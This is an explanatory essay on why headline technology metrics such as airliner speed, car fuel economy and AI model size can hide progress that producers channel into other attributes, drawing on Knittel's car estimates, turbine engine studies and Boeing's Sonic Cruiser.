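# How technology metrics watched by observers differ from what producers optimize

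## What observers measure and what producers optimize

People who follow a technology from outside usually judge its progress by one number, such as the speed of an aircraft, the clock rate of a processor or the size of an AI model. The firms that build the technology are often trying to improve something else. For example, jet airliners cruise at about the same speed today as in the 1960s, so someone who tracks only speed would conclude that progress stopped around then. But airlines buy aircraft to carry passengers cheaply. Rosenberg and Thompson, in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, measured an aircraft's productivity as its speed multiplied by its passenger capacity. A larger cabin raises this productivity even at the same speed. Productivity rose enough for direct operating cost per passenger-mile to fall with each successive aircraft.

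The *headline metric* is the single, easily found number by which outsiders judge progress in a technology, in this case cruising speed. The *producer objective* is what the firm tries to do well on, such as profit, cost per unit of service, reliability or market share. The *trade-off frontier* is the set of best combinations of attributes possible with a given year's technology. A designer at the frontier can get more of one attribute only by giving up some of another, and progress moves the frontier outward. *Redirected effort* is engineering work that a firm has moved from the headline metric to another attribute. A *stagnation claim* is a public statement that a technology has stopped, or nearly stopped, improving.

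### Why outsiders settle on one number

Observers rely on headline metrics for mostly practical reasons. A headline metric is public, uses the same units for every maker, and usually has decades of records. Producers also advertise it, as when camera makers print the megapixel count on the box. Production costs, failure rates and profit margins lack these advantages, and firms tend to keep them private.

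Even well-placed researchers may have performance data before they have cost data. The US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency funded *Measuring Technological Change* (Alexander and Nelson, 1972), a study of aircraft turbine engines by the research organization RAND. Much of the performance data came from reference books such as *Jane's All the World's Aircraft*. Manufacturers supplied some of the rest in confidence, on the condition that figures for individual engines not be published. The analysis left out development and production costs because the researchers were still collecting them.

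A headline metric may also become a worse guide as producers' priorities change. By Alexander and Nelson's account, customers in the late 1940s mainly wanted higher thrust from a jet engine, so thrust was a fair summary of progress. By the early 1950s, manufacturers had redirected considerable effort to making engines last longer and fail less often, and a chart of thrust would not show those improvements. The longer a metric has been rising, the more such a change of priorities looks like the technology hitting a limit.

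### A model with two attributes

Suppose that a vehicle has two attributes, speed x and fuel economy y, and that the technology of the day fixes their product:

x · y = T

T is the technology level. A designer can get 1 percent more speed by giving up about 1 percent of economy. Suppose T, speed and economy all start at 1, T doubles over twenty years, and designers put the whole gain into economy.

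| What the observer tracks | Start | After 20 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, x | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Economy, y | 1 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Technology level, T | 1 | 2 | 3.5% |

The observer of speed reports two decades of stagnation. The observer of economy reports a doubling, which matches the change in T only by luck. If the designers had split the gain evenly, x and y would each have risen by 41 percent, and both observers would have reported about 1.7 percent a year, half the true rate. Only the observer of T gets the right answer however the gain is split, but that observer must know both attributes and the rate at which designers can exchange one for the other. The model assumes this rate, but someone has to estimate it for a real technology.

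What decides the split is what buyers will pay for. Let a trip cost the buyer h/x in time and f/y in fuel, where h is the value of time and f the price of fuel. A firm that wants to sell vehicles picks the x and y that make h/x + f/y as small as possible, subject to x · y = T. The solution is

x = √(hT/f) and y = √(fT/h)

At the start, with h, f and T all equal to 1, the trip costs 2. If T alone doubles, speed and economy both rise by 41 percent and the cost falls to 1.41. If the price of fuel doubles as well, the best speed stays at 1 and the best economy rises to 2. In that case, speed has not changed in twenty years because buyers chose economy, although a faster vehicle was available to anyone willing to burn more fuel.

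Speed could also stay flat for two other reasons. Buyers may have no use for more of it, for instance because of a speed limit. Or physics may rule it out, in which case the formula x · y = T fails above a certain x and the technology has reached a limit in that direction. These explanations look the same on a chart of x and y, but evidence from elsewhere on the frontier can distinguish them. As Alexander and Nelson note, users with different needs choose different mixes of attributes at any one time, so the products on sale are scattered along the frontier. If some maker sells a fast version with high fuel consumption to the few customers who want it, more speed is possible but it reduces fuel economy. If nobody can build one at any price, a physical limit becomes much more likely.

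Firms also have a choice that does not appear in any specification, which is to spend on making the same product more cheaply. Alexander and Nelson sketched this decision for a monopolist. A development budget D buys some mix of better technology T and a downward shift S in production costs, so D = F(T, S). With Q units sold, a price f(Q, T) that rises with the level of technology, and an average cost C(Q, S, T), the firm's net return is

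R = Q · f(Q, T) − Q · C(Q, S, T) − F(T, S)

The firm picks Q, T and S to maximize R. Where buyers pay little extra for a higher T, it spends its development money on S, and outsiders who compare specifications see no change. The model was a plan for later work and was not backed by estimates. The paper also includes a point about institutions that seems at least as important as the algebra: an organization that has become good at raising performance, or at cutting costs, tends to keep doing so, because changing its people and habits is costly. The split of development money between T and S can therefore lag behind what buyers want.

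### Three things that can stagnate

A claim that a technology has stagnated can be about the headline metric, the trade-off frontier, or the value users receive. Such a claim can easily be true of one and false of another.

In the case where fuel doubled in price, speed, the metric, stagnated, but the frontier advanced because T doubled. Whether users benefited depends on what their trip is compared with. It costs 2, just as it did twenty years earlier, so a traveller could fairly complain of having seen no improvement. Without the technical progress, though, the rise in the fuel price would have pushed the cost to 2.83, so progress saved the traveller 29 percent. If fuel had instead kept its old price and a speed limit had held x at 1, the metric and the frontier would have behaved the same way, but the cost of a trip would have fallen from 2 to 1.5.

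Users can also gain when the frontier doesn't move. Suppose T stays at 1, h and f are both 1, and a firm sells a vehicle with x = 2 and y = 0.5, so a trip costs 2.5. If the firm switches to x = 1 and y = 1, the trip cost falls by a fifth, to 2, even though the headline metric, x, has halved.

Each sense needs different evidence. A published series is enough for the first. The second needs an estimate of how far designers could have improved the metric had they left the other attributes alone, and the economist Christopher Knittel has made such estimates for American cars. Evidence on the third is often a *quality-adjusted price*, which is the price of a fixed amount of performance rather than of one product. Statisticians can approximate it with matched-model indexes, which track the price of an identical product over time. Even a good quality-adjusted price covers only what buyers pay for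 measured attributes.

### Measuring several attributes at once

Lancaster (1966), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, assumed that people buy goods to obtain their characteristics. Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, added producers and worked out the market equilibrium. A product in his model is a list of measured characteristics, z = (z₁, …, zₙ), and the market sets a price p(z) for every list. The slope of p with respect to one characteristic is its *hedonic price*, the extra that a buyer pays for slightly more of it with the others fixed. Each buyer picks the product at which this slope equals the value to that buyer of a little more of the characteristic, and each producer picks the design at which it equals the cost of adding a little more to each unit. In equilibrium the two sets of choices match.

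A researcher regresses the prices of many models on their characteristics and reads the hedonic prices off the coefficients. The researcher can then estimate what last year's bundle would cost this year. Rosen warned that such data usually hold less information than people suppose. The price function depends on the tastes of all buyers and the costs of all producers, so a coefficient measures what one more unit of a characteristic costs in the market, but does not by itself show how much a particular buyer would pay for a large change. He also assumed that buyers cannot untie the bundle. Two six-foot cars do not replace a twelve-foot car, since nobody can drive both at once. This matters for redirected effort because a buyer who would have liked a different mix has to choose among the mixes that firms decided to build.

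Alexander and Nelson approached the frontier more directly, leaving prices out. They took 47 American engines and recorded when the first version of each passed its Model Qualification Test, normally a 150-hour endurance run that an engine had to pass before it went into production aircraft. Then they estimated the date from the engine's characteristics:

date = −1187.5 + 156 ln(turbine inlet temperature) + 18.8 ln(thrust) − 26.5 ln(weight) − 20.6 ln(fuel consumption) + 11.7 ln(dynamic pressure)

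They counted the date in quarters of a year from late 1942, measured fuel consumption per pound of thrust, and added a constant for turboprops. This extends the two-attribute model to more attributes. In logarithms, x · y = T becomes ln x + ln y = ln T, which gives each attribute a weight of one, but they estimated the weights, and so the exchange rates between attributes, from the data. An engine that is 10 percent lighter than an otherwise identical one belongs about 2.8 quarters later on the trend, and one that burns 10 percent less fuel belongs about 2.2 quarters later. An engine that appeared before its estimated date was "ahead of its time".

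The equation accounted for 90 percent of the variation in dates. When the researchers split the sample into an earlier and a later half, they found little statistical difference between them, which suggests a fairly steady advance from the early 1940s to the late 1960s. Single characteristics changed much less regularly over time. Pressure ratio, one of the usual measures, varied widely among engines of the same period because it depended on what the engine was for.

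A comparison with 28 Soviet engines showed how much the choice of attribute matters. Soviet designers seemed to have concentrated on thrust per pound of airflow, and American designers on higher turbine temperatures. An observer who followed only one of those numbers would have favoured the country pursuing it. The rates at which designers traded one attribute for another also differed between the two countries, so an index built on American data could in principle have ranked engines differently from one built on Soviet data. The rankings broadly agreed, however, and both put the Soviet Union ahead at first and the United States ahead from some time in the early 1950s.

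The method's typical error was 9.6 quarters, far too large to separate close rivals. Turbine inlet temperature, which no customer buys for its own sake, had a large influence in the equation, and the researchers thought it might be a proxy for characteristics they had left out. The equation has no separate term for engine life or reliability, which manufacturers sought to improve in the early 1950s. Alexander later became much more sceptical. Alexander and Mitchell (1984), in *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products*, estimated similar equations for milling machines, airliners and turbine engines, and concluded that, because of omitted variables, researchers could not rely on product characteristics to measure technological change adequately. *Demand Estimation with Heterogeneous Consumers and Unobserved Product Characteristics* later addressed part of the problem by extending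 Rosen's method to products with one characteristic that the researcher cannot see. A trade-off surface is still better evidence than a single number that a frontier has moved, but how fast it moved is much less certain.

### The difference from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law also concerns a measure that diverges from a goal, but for a different reason. Charles Goodhart, the British economist it is named after, describes its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to use the quantity of money to guide policy, and each tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with national income and hence inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart remarked, half in jest, that "any observed statistical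 regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control. The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about the audit of British universities.

Goodhart's law applies when someone is chasing the metric. In the two-attribute model, suppose buyers judge vehicles by speed alone, and a firm responds to a doubling of T by raising speed, x, to 4 and letting y fall to 0.5. With h and f still at 1, a trip costs 2.25, up from 2 before the technology improved. The metric has quadrupled, but buyers are worse off. Redirected effort produces the opposite error, because the firm neglects the metric, which then understates progress. One technology can go through both. Intel designed the Pentium 4 processor for a high clock rate,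 which puts it closer to Goodhart's case.

The harm from optimizing a metric depends on how the metric is related to the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of decision-making agents, describes a mild form of the problem in which the two are only imperfectly correlated, so a high score overstates progress toward the goal. In a more dangerous form, hard optimization leads to conditions where the correlation no longer holds, often with little warning. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which further optimization of the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between metric and goal. If very large discrepancies are common enough, optimizing the metric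 can harm the goal.

### Basic terms for AI models

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, reads and writes text in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of one. Its *parameters* are its adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size. *Pre-training* is the first, large phase of learning from text. The model's *loss* is its average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. *Post-training* covers the later phases that shape the model for tasks. These include reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, training data and training compute.

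*Inference* means running the trained model to answer users. Every token adds to the cost, and for a given design, a model with more parameters costs more per token. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to *overtrain*, which means training a smaller model on more data than would minimize training compute for a given loss. Overtraining raises the cost of training but makes the model cheaper to run, and observers who judge progress by parameter count see a smaller number.

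## Car fuel economy in the United States since 1980

American regulators have recorded the weight, power and fuel economy of new cars for decades, so researchers can measure redirected effort in this industry instead of inferring it. Between 1980 and 2006, the average fuel economy of new vehicles rose by slightly more than 15 percent, or about half a percent a year. Over those years, their horsepower rose by 107 percent and their weight by 26 percent, according to MIT News' *The case of the missing gas mileage*. Heavier and more powerful cars generally burn more fuel, so fuel economy would have fallen without better engineering.

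The table shows averages for new vehicles from the US Environmental Protection Agency's latest Automotive Trends Report (EPA 2026). Light trucks are pickups, vans and most four-wheel-drive SUVs.

| Model year | Miles per gallon | Weight (lb) | Horsepower | 0 to 60 mph (s) | Light-truck share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 13.1 | 4,060 | 137 | – | 19% |
| 1980 | 19.2 | 3,228 | 104 | 15.6 | 17% |
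| 1990 | 21.2 | 3,426 | 135 | 11.5 | 30% |
| 2000 | 19.8 | 3,821 | 181 | 9.8 | 41% |
| 2005 | 19.9 | 4,059 | 209 | 9.0 | 44% |
| 2010 | 22.6 | 4,001 | 214 | 8.8 | 37% |
| 2015 | 24.6 | 4,035 | 229 | 8.3 | 43% |
| 2020 | 25.4 | 4,166 | 246 | 7.8 | 56% |
| 2024 | 27.2 | 4,354 | 258 | 7.5 | 66% |

In this series, fuel economy rose only 5 percent from 1980 to 2006, from 19.2 to 20.1 miles per gallon (mpg). The 15 percent figure comes from older laboratory tests. The law still requires these tests for checking compliance, but EPA notes that they no longer reflect real driving. EPA's series estimates real-world mileage, though changes in its method make 1980s cars look somewhat better than they would under today's method. The increase also depends on the starting year, because fuel economy climbed quickly from 1975 to a peak of 22.0 mpg in 1987, then fell to 19.3 mpg in 2004.

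### Estimating the frontier from individual models

*Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel 2011) uses data on nearly every vehicle sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006 that fell under the federal fuel-economy standards, with about 14,400 observations of cars and 12,600 of light trucks. Each observation covers one version of a model in one year and includes its fuel economy in laboratory tests, weight, maximum horsepower and maximum torque (the engine's turning force).

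Ideally he would have estimated how the cost of building a given car had changed, but carmakers' costs are not public, and prices also move with profit margins. So he asked what fuel economy a maker could achieve at a constant cost, given the weight and power of the car. His basic equation is

ln(mpg) = T + β₁ ln(weight) + β₂ ln(horsepower) + β₃ ln(torque) + controls + error

T is a *year effect*, a separate constant for each model year. Comparisons between cars of the same model year determine the coefficients β, which are the rates at which designers can trade one attribute for another. The rise in T since 1980 measures how much further a later car goes on a gallon than a 1980 car with the same weight, horsepower and torque. This is in effect the two-attribute model with estimated trade-off rates.

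The controls cover diesel engines, manual gearboxes and differences between manufacturers. Knittel left out engine size because getting more power from a smaller engine is part of the progress he wanted T to capture. For the same reason, the version of the equation he based his trade-offs on also leaves out turbochargers and superchargers.

For cars, that version gives coefficients of −0.419 on weight, −0.262 on horsepower and −0.045 on torque. A car that is 10 percent lighter gets about 4.2 percent more miles per gallon, and one with 10 percent less horsepower gets about 2.6 percent more. The torque coefficient is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For light trucks, torque matters much more than horsepower, which is consistent with torque being important for towing.

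The average car for sale in 1980 got 22.9 mpg on the tests. The next table applies the coefficients to the differences between that car and the average car for sale in 2006.

| | 1980 | 2006 | Change in log | Coefficient | Effect on ln(mpg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (lb) | 3,042 | 3,455 | 0.127 | −0.419 | −0.053 |
| Horsepower | 111 | 247 | 0.803 | −0.262 | −0.210 |
| Torque (ft-lb) | 226 | 330 | 0.376 | −0.045 | −0.017 |
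| Rise in year effect | | | | | +0.511 |
| Total | | | | | +0.23 |

A car with 2006 weight and power would have gotten 17.3 mpg with 1980 technology, and a car with 1980 weight and power would have gotten 38.2 mpg with 2006 technology. Combining 2006 weight and power with 2006 technology gives 28.8 mpg, but the actual 2006 average was 27.1. Most of that gap arose because diesels fell from 7 percent of the cars on offer to 1 percent and manual gearboxes lost much of their fuel economy advantage over automatics. More than half of the technical gain (0.28 of 0.51 log points) offset extra weight and power, with horsepower accounting for three quarters of that offset.

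Knittel's main result is that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60 percent from 1980 to 2006 if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels. The table shows a larger rise of 0.511 log points, or 67 percent. His summary figure is lower because it is the minimum across the six versions of the equation he fitted. For cars, the lowest estimate is 0.485, which he converts to 58 percent, although an exact conversion gives 62 percent. For light trucks, his lowest estimate is 0.465, or 59 percent.

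*Automobiles on Steroids*, Knittel's earlier working paper (2009), put the possible gain at nearly 50 percent. Most of the difference arises because the working paper treated a logarithmic difference of about 0.45 as a 45 percent gain, when a difference of that size corresponds to 57 percent. The 2011 version, published in the *American Economic Review*, converts the logarithms and is the better one to cite.

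### Why the gains went into power and size

Buyers had little reason to pay for fuel economy because the price of gasoline, adjusted for inflation, fell by 30 percent between 1980 and 2004. "Firms are going to give consumers what they want," Knittel told MIT News, and he expected consumers to want big, fast cars when gasoline was cheap.

Regulation added little pressure to improve fuel economy after the mid-1980s. The Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards set a minimum average fuel economy for the vehicles each manufacturer sells, with separate standards for cars and light trucks. The car standard rose from 18 mpg in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985 and was still 27.5 twenty years later. The truck standard was lower and rose only about 10 percent after 1990. As buyers moved from cars to SUVs and pickups, a growing share of the market fell under the lower standard, so the sales-weighted average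 of the two standards hardly changed after 1983.

The shift from cars to light trucks also distorted the average for all new vehicles. By Knittel's figures, average fuel economy rose 19.8 percent among new cars and 15.7 percent among new light trucks between 1980 and 2004, but less than 6.5 percent for the two together. Light trucks used more fuel than cars throughout, and they grew from about 20 percent of sales to 51 percent.

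A comparison of Honda Accords on sale in 2009 suggests that carmakers were choosing a point on the frontier and had not run into a limit. In the United States, Knittel found, Honda sold the four-door Accord with engines of 177 horsepower (24 mpg) or 271 horsepower (22 mpg). In Britain, where fuel cost much more, buyers could choose gasoline engines of 154 horsepower (31 mpg) or 170 horsepower (27 mpg), or a diesel of 148 horsepower (37 mpg). The mileage figures are for automatic versions and are only roughly comparable because the two countries' tests differ, but Honda was offering different mixes of power and fuel economy to buyers who faced different fuel prices.

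Incentives seem to have affected the pace of progress as well as its direction. In the early 1980s, when gasoline was expensive and the car standard was tightening, Knittel's year effects for cars rose by about 3.5 percent a year, compared with an average of 1.9 percent for the whole period. In a regression on the 26 annual changes, higher gasoline prices and rising standards were both associated with faster progress for cars. The pattern for trucks was weaker, and Knittel warned against drawing strong conclusions from these results. If the relationship is causal, cheap fuel slowed overall progress, as measured by his equation, as well as directing it toward horsepower.

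### Was there stagnation?

Named people who took flat mileage as proof that car technology had failed are surprisingly hard to find. MIT News introduced Knittel's finding as "contrary to common perception" but did not say whose perception it was. In the same article, Severin Borenstein, an economist at Berkeley, said specialists already knew that cars had "muscled up", and he described Knittel's contribution as a credible measurement of the trade-off. Knittel described fuel economy as stagnant "despite apparent technological advances". The case is therefore good evidence of what a headline metric can hide, but it does little to show that informed observers were misled.

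Car engineering did not stagnate over this period, although the estimated rate of progress depends on the form of the equation. Using one set of coefficients for all 26 years assumes that the trade-offs between attributes never changed. Knittel tested this assumption by estimating the coefficients from the first three years only and using them to predict the fuel economy of later cars. With the equation above, actual fuel economy in 2006 was 53 percent higher than predicted. With a more flexible equation, which adds squares and products of the logarithms, it was 86 percent higher. He also compared each 2006 car with the four 1980 cars that matched it most closely on a combined index of attributes, and estimated progress at 61 percent. Close matches must have been scarce, since the average car on offer in 2006 had more than twice the horsepower of its 1980 counterpart. Even the lowest of these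 estimates is far above the 15 percent gain in the headline metric.

Higher costs could also explain some of the apparent progress, if makers spent more on each engine over time. Knittel had no cost data, so he added each vehicle's price to the equation as a stand-in. The gain for cars fell only slightly, from 0.511 to 0.483 with prices relative to other models of the same year, and to 0.500 with inflation-adjusted prices. Price is a crude proxy for spending on fuel-saving technology, so this only partly resolves the problem.

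An engineering study by Nicholas Lutsey and Daniel Sperling reached a lower figure with a different method, based on yearly averages for the whole fleet. It estimated that fuel economy would have been 12 percent higher over 1987 to 2004 if weight, size and acceleration had stayed constant. Knittel's results imply about 22 percent for the same years. Knittel thought that errors in the study's measures of engine efficiency and drag had lowered its estimate. That is plausible, but "nearly 60 percent" is still one estimate and not a settled quantity. The omitted-variable problem that Alexander and Mitchell raised also applies here, because the equation has no measure of crash protection or exhaust pollution, both of which took engineering effort.

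Knittel's estimate of how much fuel economy could have risen refers only to what was technically feasible. He said explicitly that he was not predicting what buyers and manufacturers would have done, or judging whether society would have been better off. The average new vehicle took 15.6 seconds to reach 60 mph in 1980 and 9.0 seconds in 2005, a large improvement for buyers who cared about acceleration.

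Climate policy and oil imports are concerned with how much fuel cars burn. By that measure, the complaint in 2004 that new cars were no more economical than those of the late 1980s was correct, and even understated the problem. In EPA's series, the average new vehicle's fuel use rose from 4.5 gallons per 100 miles in 1987 to 5.2 in 2004. But it would have been wrong to conclude that carmakers lacked the technology to do better. Policymakers who believed that would have expected tighter standards to achieve little, whereas Knittel's estimates implied that carmakers could have improved fuel economy considerably.

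### What happened after 2004

Average fuel economy, the headline metric, began to rise again after 2004. By model year 2024 it was 41 percent higher than in 2004, while horsepower was 23 percent higher and weight 6 percent higher. Knittel's coefficients for cars show roughly how the split between fuel economy and added weight and horsepower changed. The last column of the table below divides the rise in log fuel economy by the sum of that rise and the estimated loss in log fuel economy from added weight and horsepower.

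| Period | Fuel economy | Weight | Horsepower | Share of gain going to fuel economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–2005 | +4% | +26% | +101% | 11% |
| 2005–2024 | +37% | +7% | +23% | 79% |
| 2005–2024, without plug-in vehicles | +29% | +5% | +17% | 80% |

The calculation ignores torque and applies coefficients for cars to a fleet with many trucks. The first row also depends on which fuel economy series is used. If fuel economy rose by 15 percent, as measured in laboratory tests, the share from 1980 to 2006 was about a third. With either series, the split moved strongly toward fuel economy.

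Tighter standards were probably part of the reason, but they came after the turning point. Gasoline prices rose by more than 70 percent between 2004 and 2008, and new vehicles' fuel economy rose by roughly 10 percent over those years. In 2007 the Bush administration adopted a target of 35 mpg by 2020, and the Obama administration followed with 35.5 mpg by 2016. Knittel calculated that if technology advanced at its average rate and weight and power stopped growing, the fleet would reach 33.2 mpg on the laboratory tests in 2020 with no change in the truck share. If weight and power kept growing as before, fuel economy would fall to 21.3 mpg. According to Financial Express' *US eases fuel economy rules*, the Transportation Department put the average for model year 2024 at 30.1 mpg. That is between Knittel's two projections, which makes sense because weight and power kept growing, but much more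 slowly.

Recently, much of the improvement has come from battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, whose electricity use EPA converts into equivalent miles per gallon. Without them, the 2024 average would have been 25.6 mpg. Between 2019 and 2024, 13 of the 14 largest manufacturers raised their average fuel economy, but seven of those averages would have fallen without plug-in vehicles. BMW's, for instance, rose by 2.8 mpg but would have fallen slightly without them.

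The standards also gave carmakers reasons to change designs in ways that saved no fuel. Since model year 2011, the target for cars and trucks has depended on a vehicle's *footprint*, the area between its wheels, with easier targets for larger footprints. Trucks also have easier targets than cars, and a light SUV can count as a car with two-wheel drive but as a truck with four-wheel drive. In 2024, 77 percent of lighter SUVs met the truck definition, the highest share since at least 2000. The average footprint grew by 5.4 percent between 2008 and 2024. Buyers' tastes explain some of this, but the Transportation Department has argued that the rules discouraged carmakers from building hatchbacks, wagons and smaller vehicles generally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers*. This is closer to Goodhart's law than to redirected effort,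 since carmakers were responding to the measure itself.

In 2026 the federal government loosened the rules. EPA abolished its separate greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February. In September the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the CAFE program, issued *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), whose stated purposes include removing "regulatory distortions" in vehicle design. National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) explains that NHTSA expects the new rule to require an average of 34.9 mpg for model year 2031, compared with 49.3 mpg under the 2024 rule. The car standard rises by 0.9 percent a year through 2029 and the truck standard by about 0.5 percent. From 2030 a new definition will move many vehicles from the truck class to the car class, which reduces the reward for designing an SUV to count as a truck.

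Manufacturers already had less reason to comply because Congress had cut the penalty for missing the targets to zero in July 2025, according to AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026), a page on a car-enthusiast site. The page also cites a Reuters report that the government estimates the rule will save manufacturers about $1,289 per vehicle in compliance costs but add over $1,600 to what drivers spend on fuel over the vehicle's lifetime. High fuel prices may offset part of the change. Gasoline averaged $4.47 a gallon on the day the government announced the rule, up from $2.98 before the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards*. EPA's series ends with preliminary figures for model year 2025, so it is too early to tell whether manufacturers will again put most of their technical gains into power and size.

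## Airliner speed and the case for technological stagnation

Several well-known writers have cited the speed of airliners as proof of technological stagnation, though few named critics made the same argument from the flat mileage of American cars. In his 2011 essay *The End of the Future*, the investor Peter Thiel called travel speed "the most literal instance of non-acceleration". He wrote that sailing ships, railroads, cars and aircraft had kept getting faster for centuries, until the trend reversed when Concorde, the supersonic airliner, was retired in 2003. Airport security after the September 11, 2001 attacks slowed travel further.

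In 2012 the economist Robert Gordon used the same evidence to suggest that economic growth may have been a one-time event, and he called transport speed the best illustration. In the passage quoted by ITIF (2012), a technology think tank in Washington, he said that speed increased from 1830 until the Boeing 707 arrived in 1958, then stopped increasing. He added that aircraft now fly slower than in 1958, to save fuel. His 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* extended the complaint to comfort and fares, according to Kurt Cobb's summary for Resilience (2017).

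Speed is only a small part of Thiel's and Gordon's arguments. Thiel used it as one example among many and moved quickly to energy, while Gordon relied mainly on the slowdown in productivity. Speed matters even less in the economist Tyler Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011), which is often grouped with their work. Cowen argued mostly from the slow growth of median family income since the early 1970s, though he also wrote that, apart from the internet, material life had changed little since the 1950s.

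ITIF and the Adam Smith Institute's *Peter Thiel is wrong about technological advance here* both replied that air travel can improve in ways other than speed. But Gordon and Thiel knew that airlines cared about fuel. Thiel called the high cost of fuel the "official explanation" for slower travel, and argued that expensive fuel was a sign of failed innovation in energy. A good reply therefore has to show that faster airliners were possible, and that the industry turned them down for reasons other than a shortage of cheap energy. Boeing's Sonic Cruiser provides much of the evidence for this.

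### The Sonic Cruiser

In March 2001, Boeing announced that it would concentrate on developing an airliner that could cruise at 95 percent of the speed of sound (Mach 0.95) or faster (Boeing, 2001). Long-range jets of the time flew at Mach 0.80 to 0.85, according to a second release (Boeing, 2001), so the new aircraft would be 15 to 20 percent faster. Alan Mulally, who ran Boeing's airliner business, said customers had asked for this aircraft.

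Some customers agreed. Within two months the head of American Airlines had embraced the concept, and Richard Branson of Virgin Atlantic said he expected to order three to six, Guy Norris reported in Flight International. Others were suspicious of Boeing's motives. Airbus had just launched the A380, a very large airliner, and Boeing was dropping its plan for an enlarged 747. A prominent Asian airline in Boeing's advisory group doubted that the design responded to airlines' needs, Norris and Kelly reported.

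Published estimates of the aircraft's fuel use varied widely. At the launch, the Irish Times' *Boeing jumps ship, opts for cruiser* reported that the aircraft would burn 20 percent more fuel than a 747. A year later, the Associated Press' *Boeing boasts of Sonic Cruiser's speed, efficiency* (2002) reported that the program's manager, Walt Gillette, said it would be as fuel-efficient as slower aircraft on similar routes and would not need higher fares. Yet Boeing acknowledged to Graham Warwick of Flight International that higher speed meant more fuel per seat.

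Boeing's two statements are compatible if they refer to different comparisons. With new materials and engines, a faster aircraft could be as fuel-efficient as older jets, but the same improvements would save more fuel in a slower aircraft. Boeing had been judging the Sonic Cruiser against such an aircraft, a conventional design later called the Super Efficient Airplane, and had given both designs the same advanced structures and systems.

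By the autumn of 2002 Boeing was offering airlines a choice of two designs. Gillette told Norris that they could fly 15 to 20 percent faster, or at the usual speed on "quite a bit less fuel". The slower design would burn about 10 percent less fuel than the faster one, the Sonic Cruiser, and 17 to 20 percent less per passenger than Boeing's existing 767-300. If the 10 percent is also per passenger, the Sonic Cruiser would have burned 8 to 11 percent less than the 767-300 while flying considerably faster. Technology had advanced enough to improve both speed and fuel efficiency at once, and airlines could choose the balance between them.

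At a meeting in Seattle that October, none of the airlines rated the Sonic Cruiser's speed highly. Boeing dropped the Sonic Cruiser in December and moved what Mulally called the "vast majority" of its resources to the slower aircraft, which it promised would cost 15 to 20 percent less per seat to operate than the 767, as Norris reported. The slower aircraft, later named the 7E7 and then the 787, had a planned cruising speed of Mach 0.84 to 0.85, according to Kingsley-Jones, no faster than the jets already in service.

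This is unusually direct evidence of redirected effort, because Boeing put the same technology into a fast design and an economical one and asked its buyers to choose. Boeing pursued faster flight for nearly two years and gave up when it could not find customers. That history counts against the claim by the economist Saifedean Ammous, who argues that aviation has regressed, that aircraft makers are "strangely not even interested" in making flight faster.

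The evidence has weaknesses. Boeing never built the Sonic Cruiser, so its speed and fuel use are the company's projections, supported by wind-tunnel tests. The airlines also made their choice when several were trying to avoid bankruptcy after the September 11 attacks. In a boom they might have paid for speed. However, neither Boeing nor Airbus has brought a near-sonic airliner to market in the two decades since, which included some very profitable years for airlines.

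### What speed would have cost from London to Singapore

Boeing's April 2001 release listed London to Singapore among the routes on which the new aircraft would save an hour and 50 minutes. That is plausible, since a flight of about 5,900 nautical miles in still air takes a little over 12 hours at Mach 0.84 and about 10 and a half at Mach 0.97. Gillette later claimed a saving of about five hours on the round trip, partly, it seems, by assuming that slower jets would stop to refuel.

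Suppose the slower design burns 85 gallons of fuel per seat on this route, or about 3 litres per 100 kilometres. If that is 10 percent less than the Sonic Cruiser burns, the faster aircraft burns 94.4 gallons per seat.

| One way, per seat | Slower design | Sonic Cruiser | Extra cost | Extra cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel at $1 a gallon | $85 | $94 | $9 | $5 |
| Fuel at $3 a gallon | $255 | $283 | $28 | $15 |

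Jet fuel cost less than a dollar a gallon in 2002, so the fuel penalty was under $10 per seat. Many passengers would have paid that to spend almost two hours less on board, and plenty of business travellers would have paid the higher penalty at $3 a gallon. Cobb's article puts fuel at between 17 and almost 37 percent of airline operating costs from 2004 to 2015, so burning 11 percent more fuel adds only about 2 to 4 percent to the total.

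The bigger difference was in total operating cost. Boeing aimed to avoid a fare premium, which implies that a Sonic Cruiser seat would have cost about as much to fly as a seat on existing jets. The slower design promised to cut that cost by 15 to 20 percent. If a seat on an existing jet cost $500 to fly to Singapore, an airline that chose speed would have given up savings of $75 to $100. That is roughly $40 to $55 for every hour saved, which is more than most people on holiday would pay.

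Critics thought the gap could be even wider. Warwick reported that they expected the Sonic Cruiser to cost more per aircraft and thought crews might demand extra pay, as Concorde's had. Gillette answered that an aircraft flying 15 percent faster could do 20 to 30 percent more flying in a year, which would spread its purchase price over more passengers. But speed alone cannot raise the number of flights by more than 15 percent, because time on the ground doesn't shrink. The rest would have had to come from avoiding refuelling stops or from schedules that happened to fit together well, and airport curfews and fixed landing slots would have made that harder.

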